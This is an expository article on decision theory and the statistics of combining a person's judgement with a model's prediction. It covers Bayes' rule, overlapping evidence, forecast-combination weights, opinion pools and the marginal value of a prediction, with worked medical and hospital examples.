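# How people should combine their own judgement with a model's prediction: decision theory and evidence

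## The decision a person faces when given a prediction

Doctors, judges, loan officers and caseworkers often have both their own assessment of a case and a number from a statistical model when they make a decision. A model here is any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, from a points table that a clerk can add up to a neural network trained on millions of images. According to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions where risk scores inform judges' decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Hospitals use models to warn of sepsis, and schools use them to identify students likely to drop out.

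The person usually makes the final decision, so they have to choose how much weight to give their own judgement and the model's prediction. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can identify the best use of both. Experiments and field data are needed to measure how close people come to it.

### The parts of the problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, assemble a definition of a decision problem from statistics and economics. Applied to a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for an illness that no test can confirm in time, it has these parts:

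- The **state** is the unknown fact on which the outcome depends: the patient has the illness or does not.
- The **actions** are the options open to the doctor, here treating and not treating.
- The **loss** is a number for each pairing of action and state that says how bad the result is. (Hullman and colleagues use a score, where more is better; a loss is the same thing with the sign reversed.)
- The **signals** are whatever the doctor observes that carries information about the state. The doctor's own examination is one signal and the model's prediction is another.
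- The **joint distribution** gives the probability of every combination of state and signals, for instance the share of patients who are ill, look moderately worrying to the doctor and get a high number from the model. It therefore contains the base rate of the illness, the accuracy of the doctor and of the model, and the extent to which the two go wrong on the same patients.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) writes the state as Y, the human's knowledge as H and the model's signal as A. A decision rule δ assigns an action to each pair (H, A). The rule's quality is measured by its expected loss, E[L(Y, δ(H, A))], the average loss over all the cases the doctor might meet, each weighted by its probability.

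Suppose the loss is 4 for failing to treat an ill patient, 1 for treating a healthy one, and 0 for a correct action.

| | Patient ill | Patient healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 4 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, given everything the doctor knows. The expected loss is 4p without treatment and 1 − p with it. Treating is therefore better when 1 − p is less than 4p, that is, when p is above 20%. In general, the threshold is the loss from needless treatment divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from leaving an ill patient untreated.

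Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of illness is at least 20%. In the population the patient comes from, 4% have the illness. The doctor examines the patient and estimates the probability at 10%, while a model estimates it at 15% from the medical record. Neither estimate, nor any average of the two, is high enough to justify treatment. But both are well above 4%, so the examination and the record each gave some reason for concern. If those reasons are different, the doctor has more evidence than either estimate reflects, and the right probability might be higher than both, perhaps high enough to treat. That might not be so if both estimates rest on the same abnormal blood test. The decision to treat therefore depends on how much the evidence behind the two estimates overlaps.

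The doctor can ask this question only because the model supplied a prediction, a probability for the state. Many systems instead supply a recommendation, which names an action. A recommendation depends on a threshold that somebody chose. With a threshold of 20%, "do not treat" covers both a patient at 1% and a patient at 19%, and the doctor cannot recover the probability from the recommendation. A doctor who receives the probability can always work out the recommendation by applying the threshold.

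The standard also separates a good decision from a lucky one. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast, but it stays dry. The choice was right if it had the best expected score given the forecast. Likewise, if 15% were the correct probability for each of 100 patients, treating none would give a loss of 60 (15 missed illnesses at 4 each) and treating all would give a loss of 85, so a doctor who treats none decides correctly despite missing 15 illnesses.

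### Where the costs come from

The model's output did not determine the costs of 4 and 1. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) builds a theory on this gap. Prediction supplies information about the state. Judgement, used here more narrowly than in everyday speech, means working out what each action would be worth in each state, and it takes time and effort. A bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent needs to know the probability of fraud, and also how much it loses by refusing an honest customer or by approving a fraudulent payment. In the paper's radiology example, a machine reports that a liver mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to take a biopsy also depends on the consequences of doing one and of waiting in each of the three states.

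In the treatment example, if the harm of a missed illness were 9 rather than 4, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the model's 15% alone would justify treatment. If the harm were 3, the threshold would be 25%. Two doctors who agree on every probability can therefore be right to act differently if they weigh the harms differently. In their 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues assume rather than show that only humans can weigh the harms, but the distinction between predicting outcomes and weighing them holds whoever does the weighing.

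The loss also has to reflect what the action achieves. The table above assumes that treatment spares an ill patient all harm. If it prevented only half, a treated ill patient would still lose 2, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 33% even though the prediction had not changed. Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that an accurate forecast of who will do badly can leave outcomes unchanged, because it does not establish which intervention would help. They cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested weak or no effects on student success. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, which gave advisers actions to take, raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The two studies are far from a matched comparison.

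### Calibration and the best attainable result

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 10% chance of being ill and a model gives 15%. The doctor can take the model's figure at face value if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom it gives a 15% chance, 15% turn out to be ill. The doctor and the model can both be calibrated and still give different figures, because each figure describes a different group. The doctor's 10% is the rate of illness among patients who look like this one in the consulting room, and the model's 15% is the rate among patients with similar records.

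Calibration alone guarantees little. The table compares three hypothetical models, each perfectly calibrated and used on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 are ill. It shows the total loss for a doctor who acts only on the model's prediction, first when a missed illness counts as a loss of 4 and then when it counts as a loss of 19, which lowers the threshold to 5%.

| Model | Output | Loss, missed illness costs 4 | Loss, missed illness costs 19 |
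|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4% for all 1,000 | 160 | 760 |
| Broad alarm | 15% for 200, 1.25% for 800 | 160 | 360 |
| Narrow alarm | 50% for 40, about 2% for 960 | 100 | 400 |

The constant model only repeats the base rate. With the original costs, the broad-alarm model saves nothing either, because its highest output is below 20% and so never changes what the doctor does. But it does carry information that a doctor with further evidence might use.

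Such evidence is private information, meaning things the person knows and the model does not, such as a patient's evident fatigue or a remark made on the way out. The Bayesian benchmark measures how well all the information could be used together. It is the expected result of someone who knows the joint distribution of the signals and the outcome, works out the correct probability from all the signals, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Hardly any practitioner knows the joint distribution, so the benchmark is an upper limit on what a real doctor could achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower version in which the ideal decision-maker may only choose between the human's recommendation and the model's. That version cannot improve the decision in the treatment example, because 10% and 15% both lead to "do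 not treat", although the two together might justify treatment.

### Why an extra signal cannot hurt an ideal user

An additional signal never raises expected loss for someone who meets the Bayesian benchmark. A doctor who sees the model's prediction can still ignore it and follow the best rule based only on their own evidence, with the same expected loss as before. The best rule that uses both signals must do at least as well, because the rules it is chosen from include the one that ignores the prediction. It does strictly better when there is some chance that the prediction changes which action is best. Amin and colleagues base their definition of a signal's value on the same argument.

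*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies systems that choose which facts of a case to show a person. Private information can only lower an ideal user's expected squared error, so the designer's worst case is a user who has none. A selection that is optimal for that user therefore also gives the best worst-case guarantee when the designer doesn't know what private information users have.

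The proof assumes that looking at the prediction takes no time or attention and that the person handles it correctly. Both assumptions can fail in practice. Liu and colleagues report an outside evaluation of a widely deployed sepsis model, which raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. That many alerts take up attention that staff need elsewhere. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that even an informative prediction can make decisions worse when a person treats evidence they already share with the model as new.

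Which of two signals is better can depend on the loss. In the table, the narrow-alarm model is better when the loss from a missed illness is 4, and the broad-alarm model is better when it is 19. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a criterion that removes this dependence. One signal is more informative than another if, for every possible loss, any level of risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell also gave a second criterion, which *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* puts in words: someone who sees only the better signal could reproduce the worse one by adding random noise, without knowing the state. The two criteria are equivalent. When the state has just two values, such as ill and healthy, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, shows that the comparison depends only on the two error rates, false alarms and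 misses.

Many pairs of models, including the two alarm models, can't be ranked by this ordering. When it does rank a pair, the ranking holds for every user. For example, a prediction rounded to "high" or "low" can never be worth more than the original number. Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to explanations of a model's output. An explanation derived from the case facts and the prediction contains no information beyond them, so an ideal decision-maker who has taken full account of both learns nothing from it. If explanations help real people, they do so by easing difficulties that an ideal decision-maker does not have.

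### From Meehl's comparison to Morris's framework

The first studies compared people's judgement with statistical predictions and did not try to combine the two. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published parole outcomes for 3,000 offenders in Illinois, along with a score that counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this score at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in a book and judged that the clinicians had done better in one. A later re-examination of that comparison's statistics found a tie, which meant that the statistical method had equalled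 or beaten informal judgement in all of them.

The later tally by Grove and Meehl covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the formula and the clinician were about equal in 64, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8, which had no evident feature in common. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's data and more. Private information cannot harm an ideal user, but it seldom made these clinicians clearly more accurate than the formula.

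Meehl nonetheless thought people should sometimes override a model. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* retells his best-known example. A model gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but an observer then learns that the person is in hospital with a broken leg. The model has no variable for this, so the observer should clearly override it. According to the same essay, people who are allowed to make such exceptions see them everywhere and override far too often. It describes an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants predicted the success of business students. They saw in practice rounds that an algorithm was generally far more accurate than they were, but mostly declined to use it even though accuracy earned them money.

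A broken leg is an easy case because it almost settles the question. The doctor's examination is harder, because a finding that supports a probability of 10% is too informative to ignore but too weak to overrule a model. Grove and Meehl criticise practitioners who say they use both methods, since anyone with facts about a patient must still combine them in some definite way. Their criticism is fair when practitioners don't specify how they combine the two methods, but there is a definite way to use both.

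*Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) supplied the framework. The decision-maker treats an expert's opinion as evidence, uses probabilities to describe what they know about that expert, and then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The key input, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Use of Experts & Bayes' Theorem*, is the decision-maker's own probability that the expert would give this opinion if a particular state were true. The expert can also be a model. To interpret the 15%, the doctor needs to know how often the model gives that figure to ill patients who look like this one, and how often it does so for healthy patients who look the same.

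## How Bayes' rule combines a judgement with a prediction

In the treatment example, 4% of the population has the illness. After examining this patient, the doctor estimates a 10% chance that the patient has it, and the model's estimate is 15%. Bayes' rule combines these three numbers into one probability, provided the doctor also knows how the evidence behind the two estimates is related. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability of having the illness divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 4% equals odds of 1 to 24.

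### Multiplying the evidence

The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is the signal's frequency among ill patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a signal equal the odds before it times this ratio. If both estimates are calibrated, the doctor can therefore find each signal's ratio by dividing the odds after it by the starting odds. The doctor's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which is 2.67 times the starting odds of 1 to 24, so the examination has a likelihood ratio of 2.67. The model's 15% is odds of 3 to 17, which gives a ratio of 4.24.

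Suppose the two signals are independent given the state. Among ill patients, the model's figure then carries no information about what the doctor will find, and the same holds among healthy patients. (In the whole population the two still tend to rise together, because illness raises both.) The doctor can multiply the starting odds by both ratios:

1/24 × 2.67 × 4.24 = 0.47

Odds of 0.47 are a probability of 32%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients to whom the model gives a 15% probability of illness, 15 are ill and 85 are healthy. The doctor's finding in this patient is 2.67 times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so we multiply the 15 ill patients by 2.67 to get a weight of 40. The healthy patients keep a weight of 85, which makes the total 125, and 40 out of 125 is 32%.

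The threshold for treatment is 20%, so the doctor should treat. The expected loss is 0.68 with treatment and 1.28 without. The average of the two estimates is 12.5%, so a doctor who relied on it would not have treated the patient. Amin and colleagues also use a rare disease to show that a prediction can be far more valuable alongside a doctor's findings than by itself.

The base rate enters this calculation only once. Morris (1977) proved, for a single expert and a continuous quantity, that a decision-maker should multiply their own prior probabilities by a calibrated expert's probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Applying that method mechanically to 10% and 15% gives 1.9%, which is less than half the base rate even though both estimates are above it. Both estimates already include the 4%, so multiplying them counts the rarity of the illness twice. The method works here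 if one of the two estimates leaves the base rate out. A model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients would give this patient an 81% chance of being ill. Multiplying that by the doctor's 10% and rescaling gives 32% again.

### Allowing for shared evidence

The general form of Bayes' rule multiplies the odds implied by the model's prediction by a likelihood ratio for the doctor's findings. This ratio is calculated only among patients who received the same prediction, so the rule doesn't assume independence.

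If the model's record already contains everything the doctor learned, this last ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%. If the doctor instead knows everything in the record and more, the probability is 10%. In both cases the doctor should not treat. The same two estimates can therefore justify opposite actions.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe each source's evidence as a set of cues, separate pieces of evidence of equal strength, some of which the person and the model both hold. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. The best rule takes the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, multiplies it by a weight and adds the two results. When the sources hold equally many cues and the cues are normally distributed, both weights are 1/(1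 + λ). Applied to the doctor and the model, this gives:

| Overlap | Weight on each source | Probability of illness | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 32% | Treat |
| 25% | 0.80 | 22% | Treat |
| 50% | 0.67 | 17% | Do not treat |
| 75% | 0.57 | 14% | Do not treat |

The best action changes at an overlap of about 35%. The weights differ when the sources differ in strength, and the weight on the person's judgement falls to zero once the model includes all of the person's cues.

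A doctor who knows which evidence the model used doesn't need these weights. If both saw the same blood test, the doctor can estimate the likelihood ratio of the other examination findings for a patient with that test result, and multiply the model's odds by that ratio alone. A doctor who doesn't know can average over the possibilities. Suppose there are only two: the doctor's evidence is fully independent of the model's, which implies 32%, or the model already used all of it, which implies 15%. Treatment is then the better choice if the doctor gives independence a probability above 29%. The doctor doesn't need to be confident that the evidence is separate, because a missed illness is four times as bad as needless treatment.

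### Weighting two numerical estimates

Many predictions are quantities rather than probabilities. Suppose a hospital manager expects 110 emergency patients tomorrow and a model predicts 100. Over many days, neither forecast has been too high or too low on average. The standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size, is 10 patients for the manager and 8 for the model.

Bates and Granger published the standard solution for such pairs in 1969, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*. They looked for the weighted average whose error has the smallest variance, with weights that add up to one so that the average stays unbiased. Write s for the manager's standard deviation, m for the model's and ρ for the correlation between their errors. If the model's weight is w, the variance of the combined error is

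(1 − w)²s² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)ρsm

and it is smallest when

w = (s² − ρsm) / (s² + m² − 2ρsm).

With s = 10 and m = 8, the results are:

| Error correlation | Model's weight | Manager's weight | Combined error | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 6.25 | 103.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 7.56 | 102.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 7.80 | 96.0 |

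When the errors are independent, each source's weight is proportional to its precision (one divided by its error variance). The combination is then clearly better than the model alone. As the correlation between the errors rises, the manager's forecast contributes less, and at 0.8 it contributes nothing.

The manager's weight is negative when the correlation is above 0.8, which is the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger (8/10). The combined forecast of 96 is then lower than either input. At a correlation of 0.9, whenever the model is 8 patients too high, the manager is on average 9 too high, so the manager tends to make the model's mistake, but larger. A manager's forecast above the model's is therefore a sign that both are too high, and the best estimate is below the model's.

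Negative weights are risky because they are right only if the estimated correlation is accurate. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) restricts the weights on human and model judgements to between zero and one. Under that restriction, the manager would use the model's 100 alone at any correlation above 0.8. At 0.9, this raises the error only slightly, from 7.80 to 8.00. Wang and colleagues cite empirical comparisons in which combinations with non-negative weights did at least as well as the plain average and better than other regression-based combinations.

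The combined error also affects how many beds the manager should prepare. If each missing bed costs the hospital four times as much as each idle one, and errors are normally distributed, the manager should prepare for the 80th percentile of demand. That is about 109 patients when the errors are independent and 107 when their correlation is 0.8.

### Treating opinions as data

The formulas so far assume calibrated probabilities or unbiased forecasts, but Morris's 1974 framework requires neither. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% for a group of patients of whom 15% turn out to be ill. Taking the 40% at face value would imply a likelihood ratio of 16. A doctor who knows the model's record uses the 40% only to identify the group, and then applies a likelihood ratio of 4.24, which corresponds to a calibrated prediction of 15%.

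The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Robert Winkler also worked on this approach. The main difficulty is describing how the opinions depend on each other as well as on the truth. Winkler's 1981 article, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, allows for this dependence and gives manageable formulas when errors are normally distributed. In that case, if the decision-maker has no other information about the quantity, Bayes' rule gives the same weights as minimising the variance. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies opinions that are dependent because the experts share information, and covers both yes-or-no data and normally distributed quantities.

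Dependence also limits how much further sources can help. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case has n equally accurate sources, each pair with error correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent errors. The n sources are worth

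n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and however many are added, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, two sources are worth 1.33 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under 2.

When a person is deciding whether to supplement a model's prediction with a second model or with their own judgement, the correlation between errors can therefore matter more than the number of sources. Suppose all the sources are equally accurate, the error correlation between any two models is 0.7, and the error correlation between the person and any model is 0.4. The person and one model together are then as informative as 1.43 independent sources, which is more than any number of models can provide without the person.

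### Averaging probabilities

People often combine probabilities with an opinion pool, a formula that uses only the probabilities and a set of weights. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each probability's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, with weights that add up to one. With equal weights, the doctor's 10% and the model's 15% give 12.5% in the linear pool and 12.3% in the logarithmic pool.

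The linear and logarithmic pools differ more when one source is nearly certain. If one source gives 50% and the other 0.1%, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool 3%. An estimate of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero whatever the other source estimates, so a single overconfident source can determine the result.

The linear pool is right when the decision-maker thinks that one of the estimates is correct but doesn't know which. For example, if the doctor is sure that one side has all the other's evidence, and thinks it equally likely to be the doctor or the model, the probability is midway between 10% and 15%. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) show that a linear pool also follows from Bayes' rule under more general conditions, in which the decision-maker has specified only the average opinions they expect from the experts and wants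 a formula that satisfies a certain consistency requirement. If the experts are instead independent given the state, Genest and Schervish obtain a product formula. Bordley (1982) derived both Bates and Granger's weights and a geometric average from one Bayesian model, under different special assumptions.

The logarithmic pool is a special case of the rule for overlapping evidence. That rule starts from the logarithm of the base-rate odds and adds each source's evidence multiplied by its weight. When the two weights add up to one, the base rate cancels and the result is the logarithmic pool. For sources of equal strength, Kong and colleagues' weights add up to one only if the overlap is complete. With less overlap, they add up to more than one, and the combined probability should be further from the base rate than the logarithmic pool's result.

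The combined probability should be farther from the base rate than either input when both inputs lie on the same side of it and rest on sufficiently separate evidence. Pushing probabilities away from 50% instead would move the doctor's average from 12.5% down towards zero, when it should rise towards 32%. If the inputs lie on opposite sides of the base rate, the combined probability falls between them, even when they are independent. For example, a doctor's 10% and a model's 1% combine to give 2.6%.

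No fixed formula for combining two probabilities is safe in every case, because the right answer for the same two numbers can be 32%, 15% or 10%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general result by Peng and colleagues. Even if all the sources are calibrated, no fixed, non-trivial formula for combining their probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst source. A better guarantee requires information about how the sources behave together.

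### Estimating the weights from past cases

The natural source of that information is past cases with known outcomes. For numerical forecasts, Wang and colleagues describe a regression of the outcomes on the two forecasts, with no constant and weights that must add up to one. This regression gives the same weights as Bates and Granger's formula with the variances and correlation estimated from those cases. Dropping both restrictions lets the regression also correct a forecast that is usually too high or too low, but requires estimating more numbers.

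Small samples make these weights unreliable. Suppose the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.5 over 20 past days at the hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. Even if the two standard deviations were known exactly, the model's best weight could be from 0.62 to 0.94. *Some Statistical Results in the Combination of Forecasts* (1973) derived confidence limits for such weights and concluded that combining forecasts might bring little improvement in practice.

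Bates and Granger also suggested a simpler method, which ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error. In later comparisons that Wang and colleagues cite, methods of this kind did better than those that estimated the correlation. In the 10-and-8 example, ignoring the correlation increases the error only slightly. If the true correlation is 0.5 but the manager assumes zero and gives the model a weight of 0.61, the error is 7.62 instead of the best possible 7.56. The larger mistake is overconfidence, because the formula for independent errors leads the manager to expect an error of only 6.25.

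Ignoring dependence is more dangerous when combining probabilities than when combining numerical forecasts. Ignoring the correlation between two numerical forecasts gives both of them positive weights that add up to one, so the combined forecast always lies between them. The product of two likelihood ratios has no such limit. In the treatment example, assuming independence when the overlap is 50% raises the probability from 17% to 32% and changes the action.

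Equal weights can be more accurate than estimated ones. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports an application in which a new method's mean squared error was 10.4% below that of the estimated optimal weights and 7.6% below that of the plain average, so the plain average was more accurate than the estimated weights.

### Combining labels and confidence

People often give a label, such as "ill" or "not ill", without a probability. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) combine such a label with a model's probabilities. They first calibrate the probabilities, then build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label for each true answer. To get the combined probability of each answer, they multiply the model's calibrated probability by how often the person gives this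 label when that answer is true, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the likelihood-ratio rule again, and it assumes that the label and the model's output are independent given the true answer.

In one test, on distorted photographs, the person mislabelled 9.99% of images, the model 11.1%, and the combination 6.62%. On small, undistorted images, the person got 4.62% wrong, the model 6.10%, and the combination 2.85%. As few as ten cases with known answers were enough to estimate the rule's parameters well, because the method starts from a prior assumption that the person is usually right, with an accuracy similar to the model's.

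In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated a correlation instead of assuming independence. They asked 145 participants to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The set had 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of distortion, for a total of 4,800 images. Five neural networks from an early generation of image-recognition systems classified the same images.

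Steyvers and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every category on every image. Scores are higher on average for the true category, and the person's scores are correlated with the network's. The network's scores can be worked out directly from its probabilities, but the person's have to be inferred from their label and confidence rating. The researchers fitted the model to images with known answers, then used it to calculate the probability of each category for new images.

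The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On the least distorted images, the combination of one person and one network was right 93.3% of the time, averaged over the five networks. Accuracy was 92.8% without the person's confidence rating and 91.1% without the network's confidence. On the most distorted images, the corresponding figures were 74.8%, 73.8% and 70.1%. Asking people how sure they were therefore gave a small but consistent gain.

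Steyvers and colleagues also compared these mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of networks. The mixed pair was the best of the three only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. In their formula, as in the 10-and-8 example, a higher correlation lowers the pair's accuracy until the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker source's ability to the stronger one's. Beyond that ratio, a higher correlation raises the pair's accuracy. An algorithm did all the combining and the participants never saw a prediction, so the experiment measures how much useful information the two sources held but not how well people would have used it.

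More recent models show a similar pattern. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) examined how well people and four multimodal models, which process images as well as text, can detect synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, human correctness had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 with the correctness of any one model, while the correlations between models were 0.66 to 0.84. These are correlations between right and wrong answers rather than between hidden scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 2022 estimates.

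*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) assumes that the person is perfectly calibrated and shows that the combined result depends on the model's accuracy and on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A less accurate model can be more useful if its confidence separates them better, because Bayes' rule can then give the model less weight on the cases it gets wrong.

Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the 2021 method's combined probabilities can stay calibrated within the groups of cases that the model distinguishes, but not within those that the person distinguishes, because a single label doesn't show how sure the person was. The method also becomes less well calibrated as the model gets closer to making the best possible use of the image. If the person sees only the same image, their label then adds nothing to the model's output, but the formula still multiplies it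 in as new evidence.

The rules differ in how much they require:

| Rule | Information required |
|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | The base rate, a calibrated probability from each source, and good reason to think the evidence is separate |
| Weights for overlapping evidence | The base rate, both calibrated probabilities, the strength of each source and the share of evidence in common |
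| Minimum-variance weights | Past cases with both forecasts and the true value, enough to estimate two variances and a correlation |
| Linear or logarithmic pool | The two probabilities and a choice of weights |
| Kerrigan and colleagues' rule | The person's labels and the model's probabilities, with about ten known answers; one version needs no known answers |
| Steyvers and colleagues' model | Labels, confidence ratings and model probabilities, with known answers for a training set |

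Learning a combining rule from past cases requires a record of each person's judgement before they saw the prediction. A doctor who writes down 14% after seeing the model's 15% may have first estimated 10%, in which case the two sources look closer in the record than they were. Hospitals that keep only the final decision can't recover the earlier estimate, however many outcomes they collect.

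## What a prediction adds to what the person already knows

A hospital that has recorded a doctor's own judgements, a model's predictions and the outcomes can estimate how best to combine the judgements with the predictions. It can also check whether the predictions are worth using. The model's accuracy isn't enough to tell, because the doctor may already know most of the information the predictions provide.

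Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the amount by which it lowers expected loss when someone makes the best possible use of it. The starting point is L₀, the expected loss of a person who has no signal and takes the single best action in every case. The value of a signal S is

v(S) = L₀ − the lowest expected loss of any rule based on S.

The marginal value of the prediction is what it adds for someone who already has their own evidence. With H for the person's evidence and A for the prediction, it is

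v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H).

When the loss is the squared error of a numerical estimate, the value of a signal is the average amount by which it reduces the variance of the unknown quantity. Amin and colleagues prove that the marginal value of a prediction, given what the person already knows, can be any multiple of its value by itself, from zero upwards. The marginal value is close to zero when an expert and a model read the same X-ray and the expert has already seen what the model detects. The same model could still help someone who can't read X-rays.

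### Two flags for a rare disease

The marginal value can also be far larger than the value of the prediction by itself. In an example from Amin and colleagues, 0.1% of people have a disease. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their flags are independent given the state. In a population of one million, the numbers are:

| Evidence | Ill people | Healthy people | Probability of illness |
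|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from one source, the other not consulted | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| Flags from both sources | 490 | 100 | 83.1% |

Suppose, as before, that a missed illness is a loss of 4 and needless treatment a loss of 1, so the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is at least 20%. One flag never raises the probability that high, so a doctor who uses only their own judgement or only the model treats nobody, and the total loss is 4,000 per million people. Each source therefore has no value by itself. A doctor who uses both treats the 590 people with two flags, which reduces the loss to 2,140. The prediction's marginal value is 1,860 per million people, although a test of the model alone would have shown no value for this decision.

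If missing an illness is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy person, the threshold is 5%, and a flag from either the doctor or the model is enough on its own to justify treatment. The model alone is worth 3,310, and its marginal value to the doctor is 5,900. The doctor gains by treating fewer people. A person whom the doctor flags and the model doesn't has only a 2% chance of being ill, which is below the threshold, so the number of people treated falls from 10,690 to 590. The doctor misses 210 more ill people but avoids treating 9,890 healthy ones.

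These gains depend heavily on independence, which implies that the model flags only 1% of the healthy people whom the doctor has flagged, the same rate as among other healthy people. If something about those people misleads both the doctor and the model, the rate will be higher. If it were 20%, a person flagged by both would have only a 19.7% probability of being ill. With the original costs, the doctor would again treat nobody, and the prediction would have no value, even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

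### Shared and new evidence

Amin and colleagues separate accuracy from redundancy by describing all the available evidence as a large set of cues. Each cue is a noisy reading of the unknown quantity, and the cues' errors are independent. The person and the model each have some of the cues. The person averages theirs, and the model's prediction is the average of its own. The overlap λ is again the share of the model's cues that the person already has.

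The prediction then splits into two parts:

A = λH + (1 − λ)N.

Suppose a model's prediction is λH + (1 − λ)N, where H is the person's own estimate, λ is the overlap, and N is an estimate that is new to the person, with an error independent of the error in H. The person can recover N by subtracting λH from the prediction and dividing by 1 − λ. For example, if a hospital manager expects 110 emergency patients, a model predicts 100, and the overlap is 50%, then N is (100 − 55)/0.5 = 90. The model's additional evidence therefore supports a lower number than its prediction.

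Write τₕ for the precision of the person's estimate, τₐ for the precision of the prediction and τ₀ for the precision of what the person knew before seeing any cues. The precision of the new part is

τₙ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τₐ − λ²/τₕ),

and under squared error the marginal value of the prediction is

v(A | H) = 1/(τ₀ + τₕ) − 1/(τ₀ + τₕ + τₙ).

The model's accuracy affects the marginal value only through τₙ. Suppose the number of emergency patients varies around a known average with a variance of 100, and each cue has an error variance of 1,000. A manager with ten cues has an expected squared error of 50. The table shows how much four hypothetical models would lower the expected squared error for someone with no cues and for this manager.

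| Model's cues | Cues the manager also has | Overlap | Precision of the new part, in cues | Value by itself | Marginal value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 44.4 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 8 | 50% | 6.7 | 61.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 10.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.1 | 50.0 | 2.6 |

The 16-cue model is much more accurate than the 8-cue model but helps this manager less, although both have eight cues that the manager lacks. The other eight cues in the 16-cue model are among the manager's own ten. The model gives only the average of its cues, so the manager has to subtract the shared ones. Amin and colleagues assume that the manager also has only an average, and the average of all ten cues is an imperfect substitute for the average of the eight shared ones. A manager who remembered each cue and knew exactly which ones were shared could remove them completely and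 gain the full 14.3.

Amin and colleagues show that, for an ideal user, the marginal value of a prediction rises with the model's accuracy if the overlap and the person's expertise stay the same. It falls as the overlap increases or as the person becomes more expert.

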